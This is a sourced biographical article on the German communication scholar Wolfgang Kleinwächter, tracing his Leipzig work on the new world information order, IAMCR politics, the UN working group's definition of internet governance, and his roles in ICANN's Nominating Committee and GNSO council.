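# Wolfgang Kleinwächter: his career in communication research, internet governance and AI policy debate

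## Who he is, and his training and research in East Germany

Wolfgang Kleinwächter (born 1947) is a German communication scholar and professor emeritus of the University of Aarhus in Denmark, where he taught internet policy from 1998. He trained and first worked in Leipzig, in the German Democratic Republic (GDR, or East Germany), where he wrote about the international politics of news and mass media. In the 1990s he took up internet governance, meaning the rules, decisions and procedures that shape how the internet develops and is used, from domain names to public policy. He sat on the UN working group that proposed a definition of the term in 2005, and later on the board of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that has coordinated domain names and internet addresses since 1998. He favours the multistakeholder model, in which governments share policymaking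 with companies, technical experts and civil society.

Most of the dates for his career come from short biographical notes. ICANN (2013) published the fullest one when it announced his selection for its board. ICANNWiki, an online reference work, lists the same degrees and years in almost the same words and cites conference notes for them, so it hardly counts as an independent source. A third note appears below his 2026 essay *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* on CircleID.

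| Years | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, 1974, 1981 | B.A., M.A. and Ph.D., University of Leipzig | ICANN |
| Until 1991 | Teaching at the Institute for International Studies, Leipzig | ICANNWiki |
| 1988–1998 | President of the law section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR) | ICANN |
| 1991–1994 | Teaching at the University of Tampere, Finland, then at American University, Washington | ICANNWiki |
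| 1994–1998 | Chairman of the management board of a European Commission initiative on the information society in the regions | ICANNWiki |
| From 1998 | Teaching in Aarhus | ICANN |
| 2006–2010 | Special adviser to the chair of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly discussion meeting on internet policy | ICANN |
| 2013–2015 | Member of the ICANN board | CircleID |
| 2014–2016 | Special ambassador of the NETmundial Initiative, a project on internet governance | CircleID |

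### Leipzig

He studied communication, international law and international relations at what was then the Karl-Marx-Universität. Neither ICANN nor ICANNWiki gives the subject of his 1981 doctorate, and his entry in VIAF, a joint catalogue of the world's national libraries, does not identify any of his listed works as a thesis. His publications from 1980 and 1983 both deal with the developing countries' campaign for a new information order, so the dissertation may well have done the same, though this is a guess.

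His post was at the Institute for International Studies. According to ICANNWiki, he taught there until 1991, but it lists no starting year. The VIAF entry under his name includes the publication of a 1987 seminar that the institute organised, which offers some support for the connection independent of the biographical notes.

The institute was separate from the university's much better known Journalism Section, the only academic training centre for journalists in the GDR. In *Journalism Professors in the German Democratic Republic*, Meyen and Wiedemann (2017) studied the careers of all 25 full professors who worked in that section and its predecessor between 1954 and 1990. They found that the ruling communist party decided much about the section and that all but one of the professors were party members. The Saxon government closed the section in December 1990, and its full professors had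 to leave academia. These findings cannot be assumed to apply to Kleinwächter, who taught in a different institute, and the published research on the Journalism Section and on IAMCR documents no party or state role for him. Meyen and Wiedemann also remark that German unification ended or redefined the careers of almost all East German academics, and this does apply to him. He continued his career abroad, first in Tampere.

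### The dispute over a new information order

In the 1980s he kept returning to the subject of the New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO). This was the demand of developing countries for a less one-sided global flow of news and media, which they fought for mainly in UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. The most detailed short account of how it began is *The New World Information and Communication Order* (2011) by the Finnish media scholar Kaarle Nordenstreng, himself a participant. Nordenstreng is open about his sympathies, but he gives dates, places and wording that a reader can check.

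The campaign began in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that belonged to neither Cold War bloc. At its 1973 summit in Algiers, members declared that imperialism was at work in culture and society as well as in politics and the economy, and asked for joint action on mass communication. Two years later the members' news agencies formed a pool, coordinated by the Yugoslav agency Tanjug. In March 1976 a symposium in Tunis first applied the phrase "new international order" to information. Participants argued that the existing imbalance favoured some countries and ignored others, and that the non-aligned countries had a duty to change it. That August, at a summit in Colombo attended by 87 members, the movement declared the new information order as important as the new economic order that developing countries were already demanding at the UN.

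Between those two meetings, in July 1976, ministers from 59 countries issued the New Delhi Declaration, which contains most of the points in the later quarrel. Nordenstreng reads it as rejecting the liberal theory of the press on several counts. In his reading, it holds that an unregulated market in news would end in monopoly and a new colonial dependence, that a right to freedom of information was worth little to people without the material means to use it, and that media content ought to be objective and accurate.

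The demand about content gave the Western objection its force. Western governments and publishers defended the "free flow of information", the principle that news should cross borders without state interference. If an international order requires accurate news, somebody has to judge accuracy, and the most likely judges were governments, many of which already controlled the press at home. Nordenstreng (2013), in *How the New World Order and Imperialism Challenge Media Studies*, calls the campaign built on this objection a "Big Lie" by private media owners. In his view, the order was meant to widen freedom of information by making the flow more balanced, and dictators did not need it as an excuse for suppressing the media. The last point is true, but a repressive government might still find it useful to cite an international text.

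The Soviet bloc had its own reasons for backing the developing countries. Their complaint about Western news agencies fitted the Marxist argument that private ownership made press freedom in capitalist countries a sham. The bloc was an awkward ally for a campaign presented as democratising information, since the party routinely steered the media in East Germany. Nordenstreng nonetheless treats the alliance as decisive. In his account, NWICO rose in the 1970s because the socialist and developing countries stood together against the West, and it fell when both groupings broke up.

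The decline took more than a decade. A Western counterattack from 1976 gave way to a truce, during which UNESCO adopted a declaration on the mass media (1978) and a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride delivered the report *Many Voices, One World* (1980). The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and Britain in 1985. Nordenstreng attributes the American exit to a general turn in US foreign policy, away from multilateral bodies and towards dealing with countries one at a time, though many accounts connect it with the information order. By the 1990s NWICO had dropped off the diplomatic agenda, although citizens' groups carried the idea on. Its practical results were small. Nordenstreng concedes that it changed the debate far more than the media, but credits it with some alternative news agencies, more regional centres and somewhat more sensitivity among northern journalists.

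### What Kleinwächter published on it

Kleinwächter wrote about the new international information order from at least 1980. That year, the East German journal *Asien, Afrika, Lateinamerika* published a ten-page article, Kistner and Kleinwächter (1980), *Dekolonialisierung und Demokratisierung der Information und der Massenmedien* ("Decolonisation and democratisation of information and the mass media"). Its subtitle gives the topic as the "nature and content" of the struggle of "nationally liberated countries" for a new information order. The Institute for International Relations of the GDR's Academy for Political Science and Law, a state institution, published the book Kistner, Kleinwächter and Odermann (1983), *Neue internationale Informationsordnung und ideologischer Kampf* ("New international information order and ideological struggle"). Other titles in the VIAF list have similar themes,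 including *Kulturaustausch, Koexistenz, Klassenkampf* ("Cultural exchange, coexistence, class struggle") and a collection of documents on the developing countries' campaign.

Only the titles and catalogue details of these works were available for this report. They show what he worked on, whom he worked with and what vocabulary they used. Phrases such as "ideological struggle" were the official language of East Germany at the time, and they don't show what the three men argued or how far each of them believed it.

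The sourcebook, *New International Information and Communication Order*, appeared in 1986, and there is also a Spanish edition. VIAF lists it among Kleinwächter's works, and Nordenstreng cites it with himself as first-named author. Part of its contents is known because Nordenstreng's 2011 chapter reprints its pages on the history of the 1970s. Those pages describe a world in which the West was on the defensive, and they liken the idea of a world "order" to Lenin's theory of imperialism. The passage is good evidence of the views that Kleinwächter's work appeared alongside, but poor evidence of what he himself thought, because Nordenstreng had already published it in his own book in 1984. A companion volume, *NAM and NIICO* (1988), documented the Non-Aligned Movement's proceedings on the subject in 1986 and 1987.

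On 15 and 16 September 1987, the Leipzig institute brought experts to Dresden for a seminar on new communication technologies and international law, under a UNESCO programme that supports projects in member states. The VIAF entry again gives only the title, but the subject is close to what Kleinwächter later taught in Aarhus. The seminar took place a decade before he first became involved in internet governance, which ICANN dates to 1997.

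His own judgement on NWICO came much later. In the CircleID essay, which dates from about the end of May 2026 and mainly concerns the governance of artificial intelligence, he looks back over the UN's attempts to deal with information and writes that "this project failed". It had turned into a conflict between media control and free flow, he explains, and then fell victim to the last days of the Cold War. He puts the end at 3 May 1991, during a UNESCO conference in Windhoek, Namibia; the date has been World Press Freedom Day since 1993. (He has the United States leaving UNESCO in 1983, where others have 1984. Washington gave notice at the end of 1983 and left a year later.)

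Kleinwächter and Nordenstreng agree on the role of the Cold War but differ on blame. Nordenstreng blames the Western media owners, while Kleinwächter names the two sides of the conflict in his essay without taking either. He groups NWICO with the UN's failed 1948 conference on freedom of information, and contrasts both with the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005, where he sees a "remarkable consensus". He mentions his own part in the negotiations that came out of that summit but not his earlier publications on NWICO, so the essay does not show whether his view of it has changed since the 1980s.

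### IAMCR as a diplomatic stage

Scholars working on these questions met in the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR). Some fifty experts from 15 countries founded it at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in December 1957. Hamelink and Nordenstreng (2020) stress in *Basics of IAMCR History* that academics from Warsaw and Prague worked alongside Western colleagues from the start, at the height of the East-West confrontation.

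The East German leadership saw IAMCR as useful. Meyen (2014), in *IAMCR on the East-West Battlefield*, reconstructed this history from files in Leipzig's university archive and the Federal Archives in Berlin, and from interviews with two former officers of the association. Until 1973 hardly any Western state recognised the GDR, partly because West Germany withheld support from countries that did. In IAMCR, however, East German professors took part on equal terms with West Germans. Individual membership cost only 50 Swiss francs a year, and the association was small and poor enough for a modest effort to make a difference. In 1973 it had fewer than thirty full paying members.

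The central figure was Emil Dusiska, a former party journalist who headed the Journalism Section in Leipzig and became IAMCR's secretary-general in 1972. Before that year's conference in Buenos Aires, delegates from the socialist countries agreed to nominate Nordenstreng for president, seeing him as a progressive Westerner they could trust. He declined and backed the British scholar James Halloran, who won. In 1974 IAMCR met in Leipzig, with about 250 participants and a budget of more than 80,000 East German marks. According to Meyen, 24 of the 52 full papers and all four working-group secretaries came from East Germany. Students working as conference attendants had instructions to discuss politics with the foreign guests, and Dusiska afterwards reported to the party's Central Committee "a triumph over the representatives of the bourgeoisie".

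His plan for an IAMCR journal went less well. Leipzig offered cheap printing and editorial help. In return, the editorial board, chaired by Dusiska, would decide by consensus, which gave him a veto, and no article could attack a UNESCO member country. The Dutch scholar Frans Kempers repeated the free-flow objection, asking who would decide what counted as an attack, and the association's publication section rejected the plan.

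By then East Berlin was losing interest. Once both German states had joined the UN in September 1973, the GDR no longer needed a research association to help it win recognition as a state. Hermann Axen, the party's secretary for foreign affairs, had thought even the journey to Buenos Aires unnecessary and believed the two professors who went would have been more useful in their lecture halls. Meyen concludes that the campaign had limited success, that academic standards began to outweigh political ones in the early 1970s, and that the infighting helped a rival, the International Communication Association, become the leading body in the field.

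Nordenstreng disputed much of this in his published *Comment on Meyen's article "IAMCR on the East-West Battlefield"*. He thinks Meyen took Dusiska's reports too much at face value, since subordinates in that system habitually exaggerated their achievements to their superiors. He also objects that Meyen wrote a conventional Cold War story and left out IAMCR's role as a bridge between East and West. He remembers politics becoming more and more prevalent in and around the association during the 1970s, rather than academic standards winning out.

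The warning about Dusiska is fair, because he had to ask the Central Committee for travel permits and foreign currency and so had every reason to report triumphs. But much of Meyen's evidence doesn't depend on Dusiska's claims. The conference budget comes from government minutes, Axen's complaint from his own letter, and the case against the journal from its opponents' letters. Nordenstreng is hardly a neutral critic, since he was the socialist countries' preferred candidate in 1972 and the association's vice-president from then until 1988. Still, he seems to have the stronger argument about whether politics receded. In a later essay, Meyen moves partway towards his view, describing IAMCR as caught up in mainly political fights through the 1970s and 1980s.

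Kleinwächter does not appear in Meyen's study, which has less evidence for the years after Dusiska retired from his professorship in 1978. Kleinwächter took over IAMCR's law section, one of its oldest, in 1988. By then the GDR had long been recognized, and IAMCR, after the United States and Britain had left UNESCO, was in what Nordenstreng has called a state of stagnation. Martin Löffler, a West German press lawyer, had headed the section in the 1960s. In his report on the Leipzig conference, Dusiska classed Löffler among the anticommunists.

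ICANN also credits Kleinwächter with more than twenty years on IAMCR's council. IAMCR's leadership lists show him as an elected member from 2000 to 2004 and from 2008 to 2012. Section heads also sat on the council, so his decade heading the law section brings the total to about eighteen years, and he may have held a section post in between. He was still active in IAMCR in 2005, when he and Richter signed the law section's report on that year's conference in Taipei. The section's sessions covered spam, the protection of minors online and antitrust law in the internet age, and Kleinwächter gave the keynote at a plenary on internet governance.

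## The Aarhus professorship and the UN negotiations on internet governance

### From Leipzig to Aarhus

Kleinwächter left Leipzig in 1991 for the University of Tampere in Finland, where Nordenstreng, his collaborator on the 1986 sourcebook, was a professor. According to ICANNWiki, he was there in 1991 and 1992, and then at American University in Washington until 1994. For the next four years he worked on public projects. He chaired the management board of the Inter-Regional Information Society Initiative, a European Commission programme, and coordinated its Saxon branch for the government of Saxony, the state that includes Leipzig. The only evidence for this period is biographical notes, which list his titles but not what the programme spent, built or changed in Saxony.

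In Aarhus he became professor of international communication policy and regulation, and taught a master's course on internet policy until 2015. Sources disagree on when he started. ICANN and ICANNWiki give 1998, while *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile of him as a member, gives 1997. All three probably draw on notes he supplied himself, so the agreement between two of them is weak evidence, and only a university record would settle the date.

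### Why the summit argued about the internet

The UN General Assembly decided in December 2001 to hold a World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), mainly to help poorer countries get access to communication technology. Its resolution did not mention the internet, but two years later a dispute over who should run the internet nearly caused the summit to fail.

Much of the quarrel concerned the root zone file. A computer looking for an address that ends in .dk must first find the server that keeps the list of Danish names, and this small file contains the directions to it. ICANN managed the file's contents under a contract with the US government, and the US Department of Commerce had to authorise any change before it took effect. No other government had such a role.

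*The Working Group on Internet Governance* (Drake, 2016) gathers the recollections of people who took part in the negotiations. Kleinwächter's chapter, "Sharing Decision Making in Internet Governance", written in October 2015, describes how the subject got onto the agenda. In February 2003 a ministerial meeting in Beirut asked for a "suitable international organization" to take charge of domain names. Kleinwächter repeats a rumour that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, had lobbied for this. Delegates at a preparatory meeting in Paris that July added a working group on internet governance at the last moment.

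It first met late in the evening, in the basement of UNESCO's headquarters. Only governments were allowed to attend, but nobody checked badges, and most of the people in the room came from the technical community, business and civil society. The chair, a government representative, introduced the internet as a kind of new mass medium that governments should regulate like the press or broadcasting, an assumption familiar from the NWICO debates. Paul Wilson, who ran the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, tried to explain how the internet differed from mass media.

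By September the negotiations were no longer open. A delegate asked where states should negotiate these matters in future. The United States proposed ICANN, China proposed the ITU, and the chair sent everyone who did not represent a government out of the room. The Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society group, protested that its invitation to the summit had been a farce. Kleinwächter is not a neutral witness, because he co-chaired the caucus at some point.

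Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who tried to mediate, gives a similar account from inside the negotiations. In the UN ICT Task Force's *Reforming Internet Governance* (2005), he describes two schools of thought, one favouring leadership by the private sector and the other cooperation between governments. Both sides talked about "public policy", but nobody was willing or able to spell out what it meant for the internet. Just before the summit opened in Geneva in December 2003, the negotiators agreed to disagree and asked the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, to set up a working group.

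### The working group

The Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) had to define internet governance, identify the policy questions it raised and work out who was responsible for what. Annan announced its 40 members, including Kleinwächter, in November 2004. Half came from governments. The others came from companies, civil society, and technical and academic institutions, and had the same rights as the officials. According to Kleinwächter, this was new because earlier UN working groups had consisted of member states, with outside experts serving at most as advisers.

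Nitin Desai, a former UN under-secretary-general from India, chaired the group, and Kummer ran its secretariat. The group met four times in and around Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005, and held a public consultation alongside each meeting. The closed sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This helped officials speak freely, but it makes it hard to establish what any one member contributed.

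Desai put off the recommendations until spring and had the members describe the existing arrangements first. They listed 46 issues and wrote 21 papers. They also went through every step of a change to the root zone file and narrowed the political question to the authorisation. Desai found that once people agreed on how something worked, they often stopped disagreeing about how it should work.

Oversight of the root was an exception. The members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, but they did not agree on what should replace the American one, so their report offers four models. Three would have created an international council in which governments led, while companies and civil society advised or observed. The other had no new oversight body. Desai defends the decision to leave the choice open, arguing that opponents of any single model might have rejected the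 whole report. The members approved the report at about 1:30 a.m. on 18 June 2005, with no note of dissent.

Kleinwächter set out his view of the root in a chapter for the UN ICT Task Force volume. He compares the process of changing it to publishing a book. The registry for a domain such as .dk is the author, the staff at ICANN correct the proofs, the Department of Commerce is the publisher, and the root servers are the printers. A publisher can refuse a book, but he thought the Department had very little to decide, since it mainly checked that the others had followed the procedure. He thought an outside auditor who examined the process afterwards could be more important for public policy. His argument is convincing for routine changes, but it would not have reassured a government worried about what Washington might do in a crisis, because the power to refuse matters even if nobody has ever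 used it.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The members first had to choose between a narrow and a broad definition of internet governance. The narrow one covered only the management of names, addresses and the root, mostly through contracts. The broad one also took in the internet's social, economic and political effects, and included treaties as well as contracts. WGIG's *Background Report* (2005), a long companion document that the members did not formally adopt, describes these as the two ends of a range, with most opinions in between. The group chose the broad definition. This turned a fight over ICANN into a discussion of issues ranging from spam to the cost of international connections, in which every country had some interest, but it left the subject without obvious limits.

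They also wanted the definition to describe governance as it is, so they left out the summit's ideals, such as democracy and transparency. They compared including these ideals to defining temperature as pleasant weather. The resulting definition is a single sentence in WGIG's *Report from the Working Group on Internet Governance* (2005).

The definition begins by naming "Governments, the private sector and civil society" as the participants in internet governance. In the *Background Report*, the members admit that a list of participants was not logically necessary but say it seemed politically useful. Kleinwächter considers it the foundation of the multistakeholder model. Some governments had questioned whether civil society represented anybody, and saw its delegates as "noise makers". He writes that long discussion led to rough consensus that expertise, acceptance in the market and elections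 within large organisations could also give people a right to take part. The report mentions engineers and academics as further groups, but the definition omits them.

Kleinwächter reports that government members added the disputed words "in their respective roles", relying on the declaration from the Geneva summit, under which authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". Some of them feared that the multistakeholder model would weaken their power to manage, and in some cases censor, the internet at home. The same members rejected an amendment under which all groups would work together "on equal footing", and they blocked a paragraph on how the groups should interact. Desai ended that discussion on the last night by saying that future generations should have some work left to do.

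The members explain each of the other parts of the definition in the *Background Report*, but not this phrase. The main report does list roles. Governments make public policy, adopt laws, conclude treaties and exercise oversight. Companies regulate themselves and help draft laws. Civil society raises awareness, contributes expertise and takes part in policy processes. A government that wanted final authority could cite these lists in support.

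The objects of governance are "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". Most of this wording comes from international relations scholarship, where it is the standard definition of an international regime, a set of expectations that states share on some subject. Principles are the basic aims or facts, such as the idea that the network only carries data and the computers at its ends process it. Norms are general standards of behaviour and rules are specific instructions. "Programmes" was added to cover activities such as technical assistance to developing countries.

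Kleinwächter emphasises the word "shared". He connects it with the habits of the engineers who built the internet and gave away its design, and argues that it limits what governments can claim under "respective roles". In his reading, the definition encourages states to move from national sovereignty towards "collaborative sovereignty". He hoped for this shift, but the 2005 text gives it little support. In the *Background Report*, a rule is shared if the parties recognise that it applies to them, even if someone imposed it from above. The members expressly called the term neutral.

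The sentence ends with "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet", which covers both the technical development of the network and what people do with it. Kleinwächter refers to the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software regulates behaviour much as law does. If Lessig is right, engineers who write standards are making policy, and legislators need to understand what the standards allow. Kleinwächter acknowledges that the definition covers both activities without explaining how engineers and legislators should work together.

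When governments discussed the definition in September 2005, they had nothing to add. It went word for word into paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda, the summit's closing document, that November. Kleinwächter, who attended the Tunis summit as a member of the Danish government's delegation, finds this astonishing because governments seldom adopt an expert group's wording unchanged. *What is Internet Governance?*, an explanatory page by CENTR, the association of European domain registries, calls the definition probably the most widely used one. Governments reaffirmed it in 2025.

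### What the definition left open, and what he contributed

Governments could accept the text easily partly because it did not decide who had final authority. William Drake, an American scholar who was a member of the group, is among the critics of the phrase "respective roles". He calls it logically unnecessary and writes that restrictive readings of it have "bedevilled" the debate ever since. He also defends the group, arguing that it could not have reached consensus on anything that reduced the governments' claim, and that its whole report might have been rejected if it had tried. CircleID's *What Defines a Stakeholder in Internet Governance?* (2024) still describes the wording as the reference for most initiatives in the field, and criticizes the lack of agreement on who counts as a stakeholder and on what terms.

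The Tunis Agenda handled the dispute over oversight in a similar way. It created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the working group had proposed, and called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could carry out their roles in internet policy as equals. Some states took this as a mandate for a new intergovernmental body, while others thought it meant improving the existing ones. The Internet Democracy Project's *Unlocking enhanced cooperation* argues that the two provisions appeased both camps without clear agreement on substance. A UN working group on enhanced cooperation met four times in 2013 and 2014 and ended in deadlock, which supports the criticism.

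Kleinwächter judges the outcome more kindly. CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* reports his view that the group built bridges between the American and Chinese positions. But in his own survey of the following decade, he found only one case, a conference in 2014, in which the different groups truly shared a decision. At ICANN, everybody takes part, but decisions are made by a board on which governments have no vote. In the UN's follow-up to the summit, everybody may speak, but governments decide. In the IGF, everybody takes part on equal terms, but the forum makes no policy decisions.

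Kleinwächter's share in the definition seems to have been modest. He credits Drake with the research and the first draft. The *Background Report* prints the proposals that members submitted, and Kleinwächter's describes governance in general, as all the ways people and organisations handle their shared affairs. His wording is almost identical to the definition that the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of politicians and experts, had published in 1995. His proposal does not mention the internet, and hardly any of it appears in the final text. Drake's proposal, with its "collective rules, procedures, and related programmes", is clearly closer to the final text.

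He did contribute in other ways. He submitted a paper on "Internet co-governance" to the consultations of September 2004, before Annan chose the members, and he says that the academics in the group supplied the starting point for the definition. He has also become one of its main interpreters. His chapter is a valuable history of the disputed phrase, though he wrote it ten years later and not every detail is right. For example, he places a speech that Annan gave in March 2004 two weeks before the group's first meeting in November.

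### Adviser, chairman and delegate

The IGF was the working group's most tangible result. The group's members had noticed that governments and everyone else had no global venue for discussing internet policy together, and that developing countries suffered most from this. They proposed a small body linked to the UN and modelled on their own public consultations. The IGF has met every year since 2006. A committee from all the stakeholder groups prepares the programme but has no other authority.

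Desai chaired this committee at first, and Kleinwächter served as his special adviser. ICANN and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace date the advisory role to 2006–2010, but two profiles on the Internet Governance Forum's website give different dates. *Kleinwaechter, Wolfgang* gives 2005–2010, and *Kleinwaechter Wolfgang (Mr), University of Aarhus, Germany* gives 2006–2011. None of the four sources describes what he advised on, and Desai's short memoir of the period in Drake's collection names no advisers.

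In 2011 and 2012 Kleinwächter belonged to a UN working group on improving the Internet Governance Forum, which first met at a hotel in Montreux. The room had one large table, and it was unclear whether only the government members could sit there. The non-government members put their laptops on it, nobody objected, and the Swiss chairman treated everyone equally from then on. Kleinwächter tells this story to show that practice can be more flexible than the rules. He adds that governments alone still controlled the yearly UN resolution on the same subject.

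From 2009 to 2011 he chaired an expert group on the cross-border internet for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. According to his more recent IGF profile, the group drafted the Declaration on Internet Governance Principles, which the Council's member states adopted in 2011. If so, this is probably the clearest case of a text from a group he led becoming an official document. His 2015 chapter lists the declaration without mentioning his part in it. He counted more than 25 sets of internet governance principles by 2013 and found about 70 per cent of their content identical and only a tenth controversial. Because each set came from one region or one kind of organisation, governments and companies could go "principle shopping" for whichever suited them.

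In December 2012 he joined the German government's delegation to the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai, where the ITU's members revised a 1988 treaty. They split over whether the treaty should touch on the internet, and the United States, Germany and many other Western states refused to sign. Kleinwächter has called the conference a debacle. A few weeks later, in a post he quotes on the CircleID page *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, he warned that the quarrel was like a seven-headed dragon that grows a new head whenever a knight cuts one off. None of his biographical notes describes what he did in the delegation.

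He had sat with the Danish government in Tunis and the German government in Dubai, while the IGF listed him under civil society. The definition he helped negotiate assigns roles to groups, but people in this field often move between those groups.

### The summer school, EuroDIG and GigaNet

Alongside the negotiations, Kleinwächter helped to set up three institutions that teach, discuss or study internet governance. One is the European Summer School on Internet Governance, a one-week course that must have begun around 2007, since its fifteenth edition was in 2021. In 2021, 18 fellows from 15 countries came to Meissen in Saxony. Five teachers taught in person and fifteen by video, from places between California and Beijing. The subjects included cybersecurity, domain name abuse, digital trade and artificial intelligence.

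The European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG), a yearly conference that began in 2008, is a regional counterpart of the IGF. It fits the working group's recommendation that regions organise such discussions themselves. Participants from government, industry, civil society, universities and the technical community develop the agenda together over the year (Carvell, 2022, in *Internet Governance*). The Global Internet Governance Academic Network (GigaNet) brings together researchers in the field.

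ICANN's 2013 note calls him a co-founder of all three. His more recent IGF profile calls him "the founder" of EuroDIG, but "co-founder" is the safer description because his older IGF profile also uses it. His claim to be the founder of the summer school is stronger, because the older profile names him as its founder and chair.

In September 2022 the ICANN board gave him its Dr. Tarek Kamel Award for Capacity Building, named after an Egyptian internet pioneer. ICANN (2022) singled out his "pioneering work" on the idea of local and regional schools of internet governance. The award shows that people in the field value the schools, but it is weaker evidence of their effect, because Kleinwächter had sat on the board until 2015 and the announcement contains no figures on how many people the schools have trained or what those people went on to do.

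## Work in ICANN, NETmundial and the cyberspace stability commission

### How ICANN makes decisions

Kleinwächter had been involved with ICANN, which gave him that award, since the late 1990s, and he held posts in several parts of it. ICANN is a Californian corporation. According to its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), it holds no regulatory authority from any government, so its power comes from contracts. A company that wants to run a domain such as .org, or to sell names in it, must sign an agreement with ICANN and follow its policies.

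The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policies for generic domains, those like .com that do not belong to a country. Its council decides whether to take up an issue. A working group then drafts recommendations and takes public comments, and the council votes on whether to send the result to the board. If a large enough majority of the council supports a policy, the board can reject it only when more than two thirds of the directors consider it contrary to ICANN's interests. Governments and individual users each have an advisory committee. ICANN calls the users' side of its structure At-Large.

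Non-commercial users, such as universities, charities and civil liberties groups, are strongest on the GNSO council. They elect six councillors, as many as business users, trademark owners and internet providers elect together. But the companies that run and sell domains vote as a separate house, so the non-commercial councillors cannot pass anything alone. Non-commercial users also have no seat of their own on the board. According to ICANNWiki, the Nominating Committee (NomCom) chooses eight of the board's 16 voting members. The organisations for addresses, country domains and generic domains choose two each, At-Large chooses one, and the chief executive has the last seat.

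### The Nominating Committee

In 2000 ICANN experimented with elections and let internet users choose five directors. Kleinwächter calls the results mixed. A study group under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt then examined whether an open vote could work with hundreds of millions of potential voters. Kleinwächter saw this debate up close as a member of the At-Large steering committee in 2001 and 2002. The board dropped the elections in 2002 and left half of its seats to the NomCom, a committee of delegates from ICANN's various groups.

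He joined the committee in 2005 and chaired it in 2009/2010. His author page on CircleID lists two years as a voting delegate for At-Large and one year each as associate chair, chair and adviser to the chair. ICANN also gives this total of five years, but the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace gives six. ICANNWiki lists him as a delegate again in 2021, but the commission's profile seems to be older than that, so the sixth year remains unexplained.

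The chair leads the work but has no vote. The committee's final report (ICANN, 2014) describes a typical round, in which 58 people applied for six posts, two of them on the board. The members scored each applicant from one to four and sent 15 board candidates to a recruitment firm for telephone interviews. They interviewed six in person in London and chose two. They published the applicants' regions and the numbers of men and women, but no names.

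### Should the candidates' names be public?

In August 2011 the European Commission proposed in an informal paper that ICANN publish the full list of candidates, saying this would raise confidence in the selection and avoid conflicts of interest. The paper was one of a series of six that soon leaked. In *The EC tries to increase government control of the Internet* (2011), the digital rights association EDRi described the whole series as an attempt to extend government power over domain names.

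Kleinwächter, who had chaired the committee a year earlier, answered with a post on CircleID, *Removing Principle of Confidentiality in ICANN’s NomCom is a Bad Idea*. He argued mainly that the committee puts together a board rather than simply ranking people. If the board already has four lawyers, an excellent fifth one will not get in, though the same person might fit a year later. Secrecy spares such candidates a public defeat. If the names came out, he expected good people to stay away for fear of harming their reputations, and the rest to campaign against each other, lobby the committee's members and perhaps even buy votes. He added that the committee had selected about 25 directors since 2002 and that he knew of no conflict of interest among them. The directors who did have conflicts had come through the supporting organisations or At-Large.

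The replies below the post were mostly hostile. Kieren McCarthy, a journalist who ran the news service that had first published the leaked papers, called the committee a "black box". In his experience, there was already intense lobbying, but only among insiders who knew how the committee worked. He also described a Russian applicant who had tweeted that she might have been chosen. Afterwards, he heard two people say that the committee could no longer pick her. He proposed adding a box to the application form for candidates who wanted to make their application public. Avri Doria, a longtime ICANN participant, wanted the committee to publish names and ask for comments on them. She accepted that candidates should be able to keep their names private, but hoped that the committee would rarely select those who did. She wrote that anyone who couldn't stand the publicity would not survive the scrutiny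 that comes with the job.

Kleinwächter's case has some weak points. He treated the Commission's request for a list as a return to elections, but a committee can publish its candidates and still decide in private. His argument about the mix of skills implies that rejection reveals little about a candidate's quality, which makes it harder to see why rejection should ruin a reputation. Outsiders could not easily check his claim about conflicts of interest, because they did not know how the committee had weighed the candidates' declarations. His worry about lobbying is more serious, and McCarthy offered only his own observations against it. McCarthy also noted that only about 3 per cent of active participants ever applied, but he did not show that secrecy was the cause.

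Not everyone who distrusted the committee's critics shared Kleinwächter's enthusiasm for the committee. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that often criticises ICANN, considered ICANN's accountability weak, but it also sharply criticised the Commission's papers and did not see how publishing names would solve any major problem. McCarthy's tick box would have met the objection about reputations with little downside, because ticking it was optional.

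In practice ICANN kept the names secret but made much of the rest of the process public. Under ICANN's *Transparency Guidelines* (2012), each committee was to publish its timetable within 60 days of taking office. The 2013 and 2014 committees held open working meetings and issued monthly reports, on the principle that the process is open but the names are confidential. The 2017 operating procedures kept that principle.

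Brown, Engle and Rafert (2018), in *Independent Review of the ICANN Nominating Committee*, found clear improvement since 2011 in transparency and the treatment of candidates. They interviewed more than 60 people and surveyed 85, and roughly 60 per cent of those surveyed called the committee effective or very effective. Some directors and committee members still trusted it less because they could not understand why it had dropped competent people and reappointed weak ones. This criticism fits McCarthy's other complaint, that the committee never gave reasons for its choices, better than the Commission's demand for names.

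Kleinwächter had also called the committee probably the most democratic part of ICANN, because every group sends delegates to it. The groups do not send equal numbers, however. In 2014 At-Large had five of the 15 votes, commercial groups had six, including two for business users alone, and non-commercial users had one. Brown and his co-authors heard many, often contradictory, complaints about the balance and recommended a review every five years.

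### From the council to the board

Non-commercial groups elected Kleinwächter to the GNSO council in 2011. ICANN and the other biographical sources mention the post but no policy he started or shaped there, so it is hard to say what he achieved. He also advised registries, the organisations that run domains. He sat on the advisory board for .mobi and became an international adviser to the registry for China's .cn in 2010.

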